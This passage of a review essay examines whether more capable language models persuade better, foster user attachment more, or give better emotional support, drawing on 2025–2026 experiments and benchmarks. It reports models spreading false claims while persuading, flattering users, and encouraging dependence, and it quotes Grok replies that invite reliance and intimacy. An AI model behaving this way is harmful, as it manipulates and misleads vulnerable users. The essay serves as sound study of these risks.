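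False claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A system optimised for persuasion could therefore become less accurate without putting people off.

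### Newer frontier models

The newest models in the 2025 study, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, were soon out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people in two experiments, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, in August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot or to see an unrelated video or blank page. On the immigration question only, some people instead saw a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement. The second experiment, in November, used newer models, and each argued against the participant's existing view.

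The chatbots did better than the advertisements. On immigration, a conversation raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement by 13.5. For the minimum wage, the researchers adjusted an estimate from an earlier experiment and got 5.9 points for an advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. These figures are changes in the share of people on one side of a question, so they aren't comparable with the shifts on a 0–100 scale in the British studies. The conversations also lasted about seven turns, while the videos ran for at most a minute, so the results show that chatbots can persuade better than what campaigns use now, but not that their arguments are more persuasive per word.

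Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability are making models substantially more persuasive. They base this partly on a similar experiment with an older Claude model, which found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But the link to capability is much less clear in their own experiments, which compare current models with each other. These are the results from November, in percentage points.

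| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Grok 4 came last overall in both experiments, despite strong test scores. Chen and colleagues quote figures from its developer that put it at 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, which was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. In August it was slightly less persuasive on immigration than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which was its developer's strongest model for hard reasoning. Claude came first in both experiments, and a Claude model was also the most consistently persuasive in the separate 2026 comparison with human experts. A stable ranking by company looks more like an effect of post-training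 than of general capability, though four companies are too few to be sure.

Instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. Telling GPT-5 to rely on facts cut its effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, a bigger drop than the whole difference between Claude and Grok. With only the plain instruction, GPT-5 would have ranked first. Each estimate could be off by several points, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

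The factual instruction made GPT-5 less persuasive, which does not fit well with the theory that facts drive persuasion. Chen and colleagues also found that conversations with more explicit sources and numbers did not shift opinion more, whereas those that suggested concrete actions, such as signing a petition, did. The suggestions may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, because a chatbot has good reason to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree. Facts may also be more useful on unfamiliar British policies than on American issues where most people have heard the arguments. The number of facts is still the best single explanation, but it doesn't seem to hold for every model.

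These data are weak evidence that newer models persuade better. The experiments used different participants and arguments, so their raw numbers aren't comparable, but Grok 4 was in both and can serve as a reference point. On the minimum wage, GPT-4.1 was 1.0 point less persuasive than Grok 4 in August, and GPT-5 was 3.8 points more persuasive than Grok 4 in November. Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points to 6.0, and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9. All three changes are in the same direction, but each is small enough to be chance, and a poor result for Grok in November would have produced all three.

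### Willingness to persuade

The chatbots in these experiments almost always followed their instructions. Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in November in which a model, Claude, declined to take a side. Models often refuse when the task is to deceive someone, and their scores then no longer measure how well they could persuade.

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on 15 models, from one with 3 billion parameters to the leading models of 2026. In most of the tests, the target was another language model rather than a person. They scored each model's capability using a knowledge test and an instruction-following test. The rank correlation between capability and persuasion was 0.90 for getting a model to accept a subjective claim, and 0.58 to 0.65 for three other tests of ordinary persuasion.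 It was −0.04 for talking a model into giving money to a con artist, and −0.57 for convincing it of something false.

Capable models often declined to argue for falsehoods, so the negative figure doesn't mean they are bad at it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The ability to argue for falsehoods rose with general capability while the default score fell, and the same could plausibly happen with attachment.

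These results measure how well models persuade machines, and the most persuasive model often differs from test to test. They support the positive link between capability and ordinary persuasion across a broad range of models, but they don't show how large the effect on people would be.

### Persuasion without working out what the other person thinks

A more capable model might persuade better because it understands people better. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want. Planning with it means using that understanding to decide how to change their minds.

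In the researchers' game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. If the persuader says nothing, the target keeps its first choice, and if the persuader reveals everything, the target prefers another proposal that the persuader doesn't want. To succeed, the persuader has to reveal the right two facts and hold back others. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask about it in the "hidden" version.

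The researchers used three kinds of target. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that changed its choice only when the facts justified it. In the second, people played the same role with values the researchers assigned them, and in the third, they chose according to their own values. The table shows how often persuaders won.

| Target | Hidden: o3 | Hidden: humans | Revealed: o3 | Revealed: humans |
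|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot in the hidden version, o3 did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed more facts, averaging 5.3 per game to their 2.5. With people as targets, it asked even fewer questions and still revealed many facts, yet it did at least as well as the human persuaders. Its lead in the hidden games wasn't statistically significant, but even a tie is surprising after its failure against the bot. People often volunteered what they wanted before being asked, and some changed their choice when doing so left them no worse off, which the bot never did.

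The experiments with people were small. Moore and colleagues kept only 146 of the 422 games in the third, and the 94% success rate comes from 18 games. o3 may also have failed against the bot partly because the bot never volunteered anything, which is unusual in a conversation partner. Even so, o3 could persuade people without the skill it needed to persuade the bot. If persuading strangers doesn't depend much on that skill, improving it in later models may not make them much more persuasive, at least in a single conversation. Influence through a long relationship could depend on it more.

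### A positive slope and a weak correlation

The strictest version of separate scaling is false for persuasiveness, because larger models changed people's minds more when post-training was held constant. The 2024 results for written messages fit well with the claim that capability matters only up to a point, but in the 2025 conversations, persuasiveness rose steadily with scale among identically trained models, up to 405 billion parameters. Persuasiveness can clearly be adjusted separately from scale, since new post-training, a reward model or a limit on message length changed it by several points.

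Persuasiveness also grows slowly with scale. The version of the 2025 study accepted by *Science* reports a current frontier effect of 10.6 points, so the 1.59 points gained from ten times the computation would be a 15% increase. Chen and colleagues note that the best accuracy on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025. The persuasion data show no similar rise, though the comparison is loose because the mathematics score reflects better training methods as well as more computation, and people's opinions may have less room to move.

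A slow but real increase can look like no relationship at all, depending on which models someone compares. Suppose that differences in post-training spread models' persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is modest given the 3.50 points between two versions of GPT-4o. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points. For models spread evenly over four tenfold steps, scale then contributes a standard deviation of 4 × 1.59 / √12 = 1.84 points. The correlation between scale and persuasiveness is

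1.84 / √(1.84² + 1.5²) = 0.77.

For models spread over a single tenfold step, scale contributes only 0.46 points and the correlation drops to 0.29, below the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treat as low, although the slope is the same in both cases. Size would therefore be a poor guide to which of this year's leading models is the most persuasive, but a good one for comparing them with a model small enough to run on a phone.

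## Do more capable models encourage attachment more?

Encouragement of attachment has not consistently risen or fallen with capability. Capability rose throughout both periods for which there are comparisons, but relationship-seeking behaviour increased across models released from 2023 to 2025, while a related set of behaviours became rarer in several companies' models between 2025 and late 2026. Among models available at the same time, which company built a model seems to predict its behaviour better than how capable the model is.

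These studies measure how models behave, not how attached people become. Researchers send models messages from people who seem to want a bond and score the replies, so they can compare dozens of models. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues showed that more relationship-seeking by a model doesn't always mean more attachment.

### Short tests of four models

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, identified 31 user behaviours in 53 Reddit posts in which people described companionship with an AI. These behaviours included naming the system, preferring it to people and using it in place of therapy. Three open models then generated 368 prompts covering all 31 behaviours. Each tested model answered every prompt once, and another model, Qwen-3, rated the answers for traits that reinforce companionship (human-like claims, excessive agreement, attempts to prolong the conversation, and suggestions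 that the AI is better than people) and traits that maintain boundaries (such as pointing the user to friends or professionals, or declining a human role).

All four models reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's open model Gemma-3 did this the most and Microsoft's open model Phi-4 the least. The two commercial models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, fell in between. They are probably the most capable of the four, so the order doesn't follow capability, though four models are far too few to rule out a relationship.

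The models' ranking also changed with the kind of message. When users spoke of love or friendship, Claude was the most likely to resist being treated as a person. When they disclosed loneliness, grief or anxiety, Claude set boundaries about as rarely as Gemma-3, while o3-mini set them more often. This reversal between Claude and o3-mini is hard to explain by a difference in general capability, but it could reflect different decisions about which situations call for caution.

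*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) used longer exchanges. In its benchmark, AnthroBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro plays a user who wants friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning. This simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four leading models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The researchers looked for 14 human-like behaviours, including empathy, claims of emotion and claims to have a body.

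The four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common category for all of them, and claims of a body or a personal history were much rarer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the companies' post-training had converged on friendly behaviour without claims of a childhood or family. That is plausible, but the models were also similar in capability, so this comparison could hardly have detected any effect of capability.

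AnthroBench also shows that single-reply tests can miss behaviours that appear later in a conversation. Nine of the 14 behaviours first appeared after the first reply in at least half of the conversations that contained them. A model that seems restrained in INTIMA, which tests single replies, might therefore be less restrained in a longer conversation.

### Twenty-six models from six companies

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared many more models. They used 969 opening messages, 322 of them real messages to ChatGPT and the rest close rewrites of real ones. They wrote nine rules for replies and identified which rules each message might lead a model to break, for a total of 3,147 checks.

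Several rules forbid relationship-seeking behaviour, such as inventing a personal life, expressing emotions, offering to replace human relationships, or using hooks to keep the user talking. Others forbid flattery, deference to mistaken claims, artificially human speech, saying "we" as if the model were human, and failing to disclose that it is an AI. The overall rate therefore reflects sycophancy and style as well as relationship-seeking. These are the results for ten of the models.

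| Model | Released | Checks failed in first replies | Checks failed in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 33.6% | 47.3% |
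| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April 2026 | 55.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 57.2% | 62.6% |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 67.3% | not tested |

The longer conversations had up to five turns, and one bad reply was enough to fail a check, so those rates are naturally higher.

Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI broke fewer rules in their first replies than older ones from the same company. Since newer models are also more capable, capability and restraint rose together within these companies. In 19 months, xAI went from the worst rate of all 26 models to the best. Grok-4.7 came out after the opening messages were public, but it also did best on the longer conversations, which Huang and colleagues kept private, so training on the published test does not fully explain its results.

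Among models released in the same month, however, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 broke more rules than Grok-4.7, even though both scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general capability. Extra reasoning also didn't help Claude Opus 4.6, which failed 30.8% of checks when it answered immediately and 30.9% when it could first think for up to 10,000 tokens (word fragments).

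Five Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba provide the closest thing to a clean test of the effect of size. They share a developer and a generation, so their post-training should differ less than that of models from different companies.

| Parameters (billions) | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks failed | 61.2% | 65.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% | 54.9% |

A straight line through these points falls by about 6.5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The rank correlation is −0.90, though with only five models that could be chance. The larger models were less deferential and flattering, but they expressed emotion and imitated human speech no less than the smaller ones. Scale seems to have reduced sycophancy here but not some of the behaviour most relevant to attachment. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a much newer model from the same company, did no better than the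 32-billion-parameter one.

People may not notice much difference between larger and smaller models in a short conversation. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), roughly 20 people talked with a robot that ran models of 4, 8 or 30 billion parameters. Their ratings of its understanding, humor and intelligence overlapped heavily across the three sizes, and they showed no clear preference for the largest. A sample this small could easily have missed a modest difference. Participants who often used AI also seemed more sensitive to the models' abilities.

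The rates from Huang and colleagues also have limits. Small changes of wording reversed the verdict in 22% of the comparisons they checked. Claude Opus 4.6 had the sixth-lowest rate on first replies but came 14th of 16 in longer conversations, mainly because of flattery and human-sounding speech. GPT-4o, which many users mourned, did better than Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on both first replies and, where tested, longer conversations. The researchers tested it without the instructions and memory that ChatGPT adds, so they may not have seen the behaviour that people missed. Still, GPT-4o's result suggests that a count of broken rules is a weak guide to which models people will bond with. The count also doesn't measure how well a model supports someone, and *CompanionBench* reports that warmth and substantive support diverge across 28 systems.

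### Eight models under growing pressure

In documented cases of harm, users usually began with something ordinary rather than a request for love, then went a little further each time the chatbot went along with it. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this pattern.

Claude Sonnet 4 played the user as one of four personas: Jamie, a 22-year-old computer science student; Sofia, a 34-year-old office manager who writes fiction; Priya, a 41-year-old lawyer; and Ray, a 58-year-old widower. Each conversation opened with an everyday matter, such as an exam topic or a difficult friendship, and lasted up to 12 turns.

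In three of the five conditions, the user escalated in only one way, by treating the model as a conscious person, by expressing affection for it, or by handing over decisions and relying on it instead of people. The fourth condition combined all three, and in the fifth, the control, the user did none of them. An affectionate user might begin by saying that the conversations felt easy, ask midway whether the two of them were friends, and end close to a declaration of love. If the model pushed back, the user kept trying, and could stop early only after repeated refusals or once the model had conceded so much that there was nothing left to ask for. Each of the eight models had five conversations for every combination of the four personas and five conditions, for a total of 800.

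Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, rated every reply on seven signals, from 0 (maintains a boundary) through 1 (neutral) and 2 (mildly reinforcing) to 3 (actively reinforcing). The personhood score uses one signal, accepting claims that the model has a mind, a body or a relationship with the user. The affection score averages two, returning the user's affection and raising emotional matters unprompted. The dependence score averages three, agreeing to stand in for people, taking on decisions that belong to the user, and going along with repeated requests for reassurance. The totals exclude the seventh signal, building a story of the model's lasting identity, because the judges agreed on it too rarely.

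The overall score is the mean of the three. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it is (0.051 + 0.109 + 0.257) / 3 = 0.139. The table gives the scores assigned by Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, averaged over all five conditions.

| Company | Model | Personhood | Affection | Dependence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.051 | 0.109 | 0.257 | 0.139 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.080 | 0.239 | 0.457 | 0.259 |
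| OpenAI | GPT-5 nano | 0.151 | 0.291 | 0.739 | 0.393 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 | 0.148 | 0.346 | 0.714 | 0.403 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.547 | 0.906 | 0.951 | 0.801 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.904 | 0.817 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.654 | 0.863 | 0.948 | 0.821 |
| xAI | Grok 3 Fast | 0.828 | 1.141 | 0.991 | 0.987 |

Even the highest average is close to neutral, partly because it includes control conversations in which nobody sought a bond. But in conversations with escalation, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused until the user gave up in 71 of 80, whereas Gemini 3 Flash conceded everything in 74 of 80. When a simulated user relied on Grok 4.1 Fast for decisions, it replied, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments." All eight models except the two Claude models scored significantly higher with all three kinds of escalation than in the control condition.

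### Company or size?

Each company's two models rank next to each other. Eight models can be split into four pairs in 105 ways, and only one of those ways pairs first with second, third with fourth, and so on, so this would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

Two models from the same company usually differ less than two models from different companies. The gap between a company's two models is 0.120 for Anthropic, 0.010 for OpenAI, 0.016 for Google and 0.166 for xAI, an average of 0.078. The 24 pairs of models from different companies differ by 0.42 on average, and 20 of those gaps are larger than the biggest gap within a company. The four exceptions are Claude Sonnet 4.6 against each of the GPT models, and Grok 4.1 Fast against each of the Gemini models.

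The company clearly matters. Singh and colleagues conclude that whatever shapes this behaviour, "it is not the parameter count", but their data can't support that. The paper reports neither parameter counts nor capability scores, and it includes only two models per company. Two of the four pairs don't compare a small model with a large one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash are successive generations of the same product line, and so are the two Grok models.

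The remaining two comparisons involve size. GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5.3 scored almost the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored significantly higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models were more careful.

The larger or newer model in each pair is probably the more capable one. If so, moving from the weaker model to the stronger one changes the score by +0.120, +0.010, +0.016 and −0.166. The average change is −0.005, which is close to zero, but with only four such different values, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.19 to +0.18. An increase of 0.18 would more than double Claude Haiku's score. The experiment therefore shows that capability matters less than which company made the model across these eight models, but it doesn't rule out an effect of capability.

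Singh and colleagues attribute the differences between companies to post-training. This is the most likely explanation, because post-training readily changes a model's manner. But companies also differ in their training data and base models, and the experiment did not vary any of these.

### Two judges, one ranking and different verdicts

Claude Sonnet 4 both played the user and served as the main judge, and Claude models came out best, so bias towards Claude models is a concern. Scores from GPT-5.2 mostly remove that concern, at least for the judging. Its ranking of the eight models has a correlation of 0.98 with Sonnet 4's, and the two differ only in the order of one pair of adjacent models.

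The judges disagreed much more about whether escalation had an effect. The researchers had planned 24 contrasts, one for each pairing of a model with a single kind of escalation. Each compared the score on the matching measure with the score in control conversations. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, 22 contrasts showed a significant increase, but only 12 did with GPT-5.2. The judges differed on whether there was a significant increase in 10 contrasts, and their estimated effects had opposite signs in seven of the 24.

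This happened because the judges used the bottom of the scale differently. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52% of replies as 0, while GPT-5.2 scored only 9% as 0 and mostly chose 1 instead. In the control condition, Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 0.289 and GPT-5.2's was 1.207.

This can change a result. Suppose a model explains an exam topic in a control conversation and, in another conversation, tells an affectionate user that it has no feelings. A judge who scores both replies 0 finds that escalation has no effect. A judge who scores the explanation as neutral (1) and the denial of feelings as a boundary (0) finds an effect of −1, as if pressure had made the model more careful. The second reading arguably fits the written scale better, because explaining an exam topic doesn't set a boundary. Singh and colleagues suspect a different problem, that GPT-5.2 overapplied an instruction to score ordinary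 empathy toward distressed users as 1.

Rank correlations can't reveal such a disagreement, because they depend only on order. Across all 800 conversations the judges' overall scores correlated at 0.80, but much of that came from the large differences between models. Among conversations with the same model, the correlation averaged 0.47. The broad order of the companies is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the gaps is uncertain: the highest-scoring model has 7.1 times the score of the lowest according to one judge and 2.4 times according to the other. No human raters have yet settled which judge is more accurate.

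### The rise across 100 models

The best evidence that more capable models encourage attachment more comes from Kirk and colleagues' study of 100 models from 2023 to 2025. Each model replied once to each of the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 rated the replies for relationship-seeking behaviour. The ratings rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21).

At that rate, models move about a fifth of the whole scale in two years, which brings them close to the level that mattered in the month-long trial. The median 2025 model behaved like Llama with the steering vector at a strength of 0.28, where 0 is the unmodified model and 0.5 is the setting that elicited the most attachment.

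General capability rose over the same years, but the analysis used release date as its only predictor, so the yearly rise could have come from at least two sources:

0.95 = (b × g) + (c × f).

Here g is the yearly growth in capability, and b is how much relationship-seeking each unit of capability adds. The yearly shift in how companies post-train their models is f, and c is the effect of that shift. One known number can't determine both products, so capability could account for all of the rise or none of it. If changes in post-training had raised scores by 1.5 points a year, growth in capability would have lowered them by 0.55 points a year.

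Post-training probably played a part. The steered Llama model moved across much of the same scale with little change in its benchmark scores, so behaviour can shift this far without any gain in capability. Kirk and colleagues suspect that companies have trained their models on people's ratings of brief conversations, in which a friendly model is most appealing. If every large developer did this, the shared practice would increase relationship-seeking across the industry.

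However, capability and post-training may not be fully separate causes. A more capable model could learn more about what raters like from the same ratings, and capability would then have its effect through post-training. The mix of companies in the sample may also have changed from year to year, and the regression did not adjust for that.

The results from Huang and colleagues weaken the case for a simple link between capability and relationship-seeking. If both trends are real, relationship-seeking rose alongside capability until 2025 and then fell at several companies while capability kept rising. Changing priorities in post-training could explain that reversal better than a fixed effect of capability, which would not change direction. However, the two studies used different prompts and scored different behaviours, which may account for part of the apparent reversal.

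### Default behaviour and what a model could do

Someone could accept all these results and still believe that capability matters, because the tests mostly measure propensity (how models behave by default), not how much attachment an operator could make them elicit.

A model's default behaviour is easy to change. Ibrahim and colleagues prompted one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to show either many or few human-like behaviours, and 1,101 people each talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. Participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. Instructions alone produced this gap, which is striking because the four unprompted models had similar profiles.

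Users can change the default too. Kirk and colleagues simulated people who asked a model, partway through a conversation, to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool. Models whose manner was set by a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on the ten-point scale. A shift that large would take about four years at the pace of the industry-wide trend.

CoMPASS comes closer to testing limits because its simulated users keep pushing. But only the users apply pressure, and the test scores how a model responds to advances rather than how well it could make them. Claude Haiku's 71 refusals show that Anthropic trained it to resist this kind of user, but they are weak evidence of how attached people would become to the same model if it had been trained as a companion. The test's twelve turns may also be too few, since Grok 3 Fast ended up calling the user "my beloved" in a single trial run of 36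 turns.

Although the rates fell at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, newer models could still be better at building a bond when asked, even if they are less likely to try. The persuasion tests with false claims showed the same pattern. None of the four benchmarks can rule this out, because none gave models of different capability the same instruction to build a bond.

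## Does skill at emotional support rise with general capability?

In tests of emotional support, strong general-purpose models tend to do better than weak ones, and a company's newer models usually do better than its older ones. But skill at support may be a poor guide to how attached people become. GPT-4o, which many users mourned, came 27th of 28 models in the largest of these tests.

### Written tests

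The link with capability was closest in an early test that resembled an exam. Paech (2023) introduced EQ-Bench, a set of 60 questions in which a model reads a dialogue and predicts how intensely the characters feel various emotions. Models score higher the closer their predictions are to the reference ratings. Suppose a character receives a grudging apology, and the reference ratings are 6 for anger and 1 for relief. A model that answers 5 and 2 is nearly right, while one that answers 1 and 8 has treated the apology as sincere.

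EQ-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. MMLU scores therefore account for about 94% of the variation in EQ-Bench scores, which leaves little for a separate emotional skill to explain. Paech suggests that both tests may capture broad intelligence. The models also varied widely in ability, which tends to raise any correlation.

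Predicting what a fictional character feels is quite different from comforting someone. A later version, EQ-Bench 3, uses role-plays instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the models' replies in pairs on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the reply validates or challenges the person as the scene requires. The leaderboard also shows a warmth rating, which doesn't count toward the score.

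### Comparison with human supporters

*HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people. Sixteen models and a pool of 12 people wrote the next reply in 300 conversations in which someone was seeking support. Human raters then compared pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. They preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, and rated the rest as ties.

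The paper also turns head-to-head comparisons into a rating for each model. Across 15 models, this rating correlated at 0.70 with general capability on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. That is a clear link, but it leaves about half of the variation in the ratings unexplained. The correlation also varies widely when recalculated from the published scores for different groups of models.

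| Models included | Number | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.70 |
| Index score of 48 or lower | 9 | 0.86 |
| Index score of 55 or higher | 6 | 0.16 |
| All except Google's | 12 | 0.91 |

The drop from 0.86 to 0.16 may mean that the benefit of capability levels off. Or the benefit may continue, and Google's training may happen to produce less supportive replies. Two of the six strongest models are Google's, and both did badly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the same index score as OpenAI's o3 but a support rating 116 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60 on the index but had a lower support rating than GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 42. Fifteen models are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since it is easy to find a pattern by choosing which models to leave out after seeing the results.

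Companies' training choices don't explain the whole correlation. OpenAI's four models finished in the order of their index scores, as did Meta's three. The rank correlation was 0.6 for Anthropic's four models and 0.5 for Google's three. Each correlation is very uncertain, but all four are positive.

*HEART* measures how empathetic a reply sounds to an outsider, not whether it helped the person seeking support. Human supporters used a wider range of approaches, while the models relied heavily on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. In 20 conversations where the person was angry or resisted help, the best models only matched the average human. There is also a conflict of interest, because Hippocratic AI staff helped write the paper and the company's model, Polaris 4.0, received the second-highest rating.

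AI judges agreed with human raters 78.7% of the time, about as often as the human raters agreed with each other (79.5%). In ambiguous cases, agreement fell to 61.3%, and the AI judges tended to favour warm replies that would suit almost any conversation. That is a concern for larger tests, which often have no human raters.

### CompanionBench

The broadest comparison is *CompanionBench*, from August 2026. Each of 28 models had 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated people in English and their 500 counterparts in Chinese. A language model trained on real users' messages played the simulated people.

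Three AI judges scored each of ten skills from 1 to 10. Four concern emotions directly: recognising them, understanding their causes, validating them and helping the person manage them. The other six are tolerating uncertainty without rushing to fix it, giving the kind of recognition the person wants, sharing in good news, challenging distorted self-criticism, keeping continuity with earlier conversations, and maintaining boundaries and safety. The researchers adjusted the scores for how strict each judge was.

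Every simulated person also had a hidden list of things to disclose, arranged in three layers from superficial to deeply private. Each layer opened under its own conditions, and certain mistakes, such as lecturing, made the person withdraw. In the paper's example, a woman says she is getting married next year and is terrified. If the model only sympathises with how much she is dealing with, she reveals nothing new. If it recognises that marriage feels to her like giving up her own say, she admits that her biggest fear is losing control of her life. The warmest-sounding reply, which calls her "sweetheart", tells her the fear is normal and predicts a happy marriage, makes her withdraw.

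The table shows 16 of the models. The errors are of middle severity, such as empty encouragement or preaching, and come from about 500 English conversations.

| Rank in English | Model | English score | Chinese score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 8.27 | 8.34 | 21 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.24 | 8.16 | 71 |
| 3 | GPT-5.4 | 8.21 | 8.21 | 30 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.06 | 8.15 | 92 |
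| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.04 | 7.92 | 64 |
| 15 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 7.77 | 7.92 | 127 |
| 16 | Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 7.71 | 7.57 | 176 |
| 18 | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 7.61 | 7.50 | 234 |
| 19 | GPT-4.1 | 7.58 | 7.27 | 113 |
| 20 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.48 | 7.12 | 224 |
| 22 | MiniMax M3 | 7.38 | 7.07 | 160 |
| 24 | Doubao character model, newer | 6.99 | 6.81 | 227 |
| 25 | Llama 4 Maverick | 6.57 | 6.00 | 165 |
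| 26 | MiniMax M2-her | 6.56 | 5.72 | 320 |
| 27 | GPT-4o | 5.83 | 5.54 | 642 |
| 28 | Doubao character model, older | 4.28 | 5.46 | 1,811 |

The top three are too close to separate in English. The paper gives no general capability scores, but the models rank roughly as such scores would predict. OpenAI's five models finished in order of release in both languages, and Anthropic's three in order of size. There are exceptions, such as Zhipu's GLM-5, which did slightly better in English than its successors, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2.

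Size alone made little difference to average scores within the Qwen3.5 family. Increasing the parameter count from 35 to 397 billion added 0.16 points in English and 0.42 in Chinese, while 2.44 points separate GPT-4o from GPT-5.5 in English. The Qwen parameter counts somewhat exaggerate the difference in size, because the smallest model uses only 3 billion parameters for each word it writes and the largest uses 17 billion. The largest Qwen model made about half as many errors of middle severity as the smallest, so the small gain in average score understates the benefit of size, particularly if a single bad reply can do harm.

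The three models in the test that their developers had optimised for role-play all ranked in the bottom five. MiniMax's general-purpose model, M3, scored 0.82 points higher in English than the company's role-play model, M2-her. If people become attached to role-play characters, skill at emotional support is probably not the main reason, though the study had no data on real users' attachment.

These results have several weaknesses. The judges came from the same families as some of the top models, and one judge, GPT-5.1, favoured OpenAI's models by 0.21 points in English and 0.28 in Chinese. The adjustment for strictness reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias is large enough to change the order at the top, but it can't explain GPT-4o's low rank, since GPT-4o is also from OpenAI. Each simulated person met each model only once. The study also had no human supporters for comparison,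 so GPT-5.5's score of 8.27 doesn't show whether it is better or worse than a good friend or a counsellor.

### Warm wording and substantive support

*CompanionBench* concludes that a model can use warm wording without offering substantive support. Between the best and worst models, scores for recognising emotions fell from 8.75 to 5.05, while scores for tolerating uncertainty fell further, from 8.75 to 3.08. A weak model might correctly say that someone sounds frightened, then immediately tell them to look on the bright side.

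The error counts fit this pattern. Empty encouragement and forced positivity made up 84% of the medium-severity errors in English. A second score, from 0 to 1, subtracts points for errors. With that penalty, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 0.78 to 0.55 and GPT-5.4 from 0.84 to 0.76, so the gap between them grew from 0.06 to 0.21.

The evidence for a general split between warmth and substance is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because the study never scored warmth separately. The paper calls the score before deductions "verbal warmth", but that score is the average of the ten skills meant to measure substance. Models with higher scores also tended to make fewer errors. The data do show that hollow encouragement is a common way to fail, and that more capable models do it less.

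### Prompts and personal preferences

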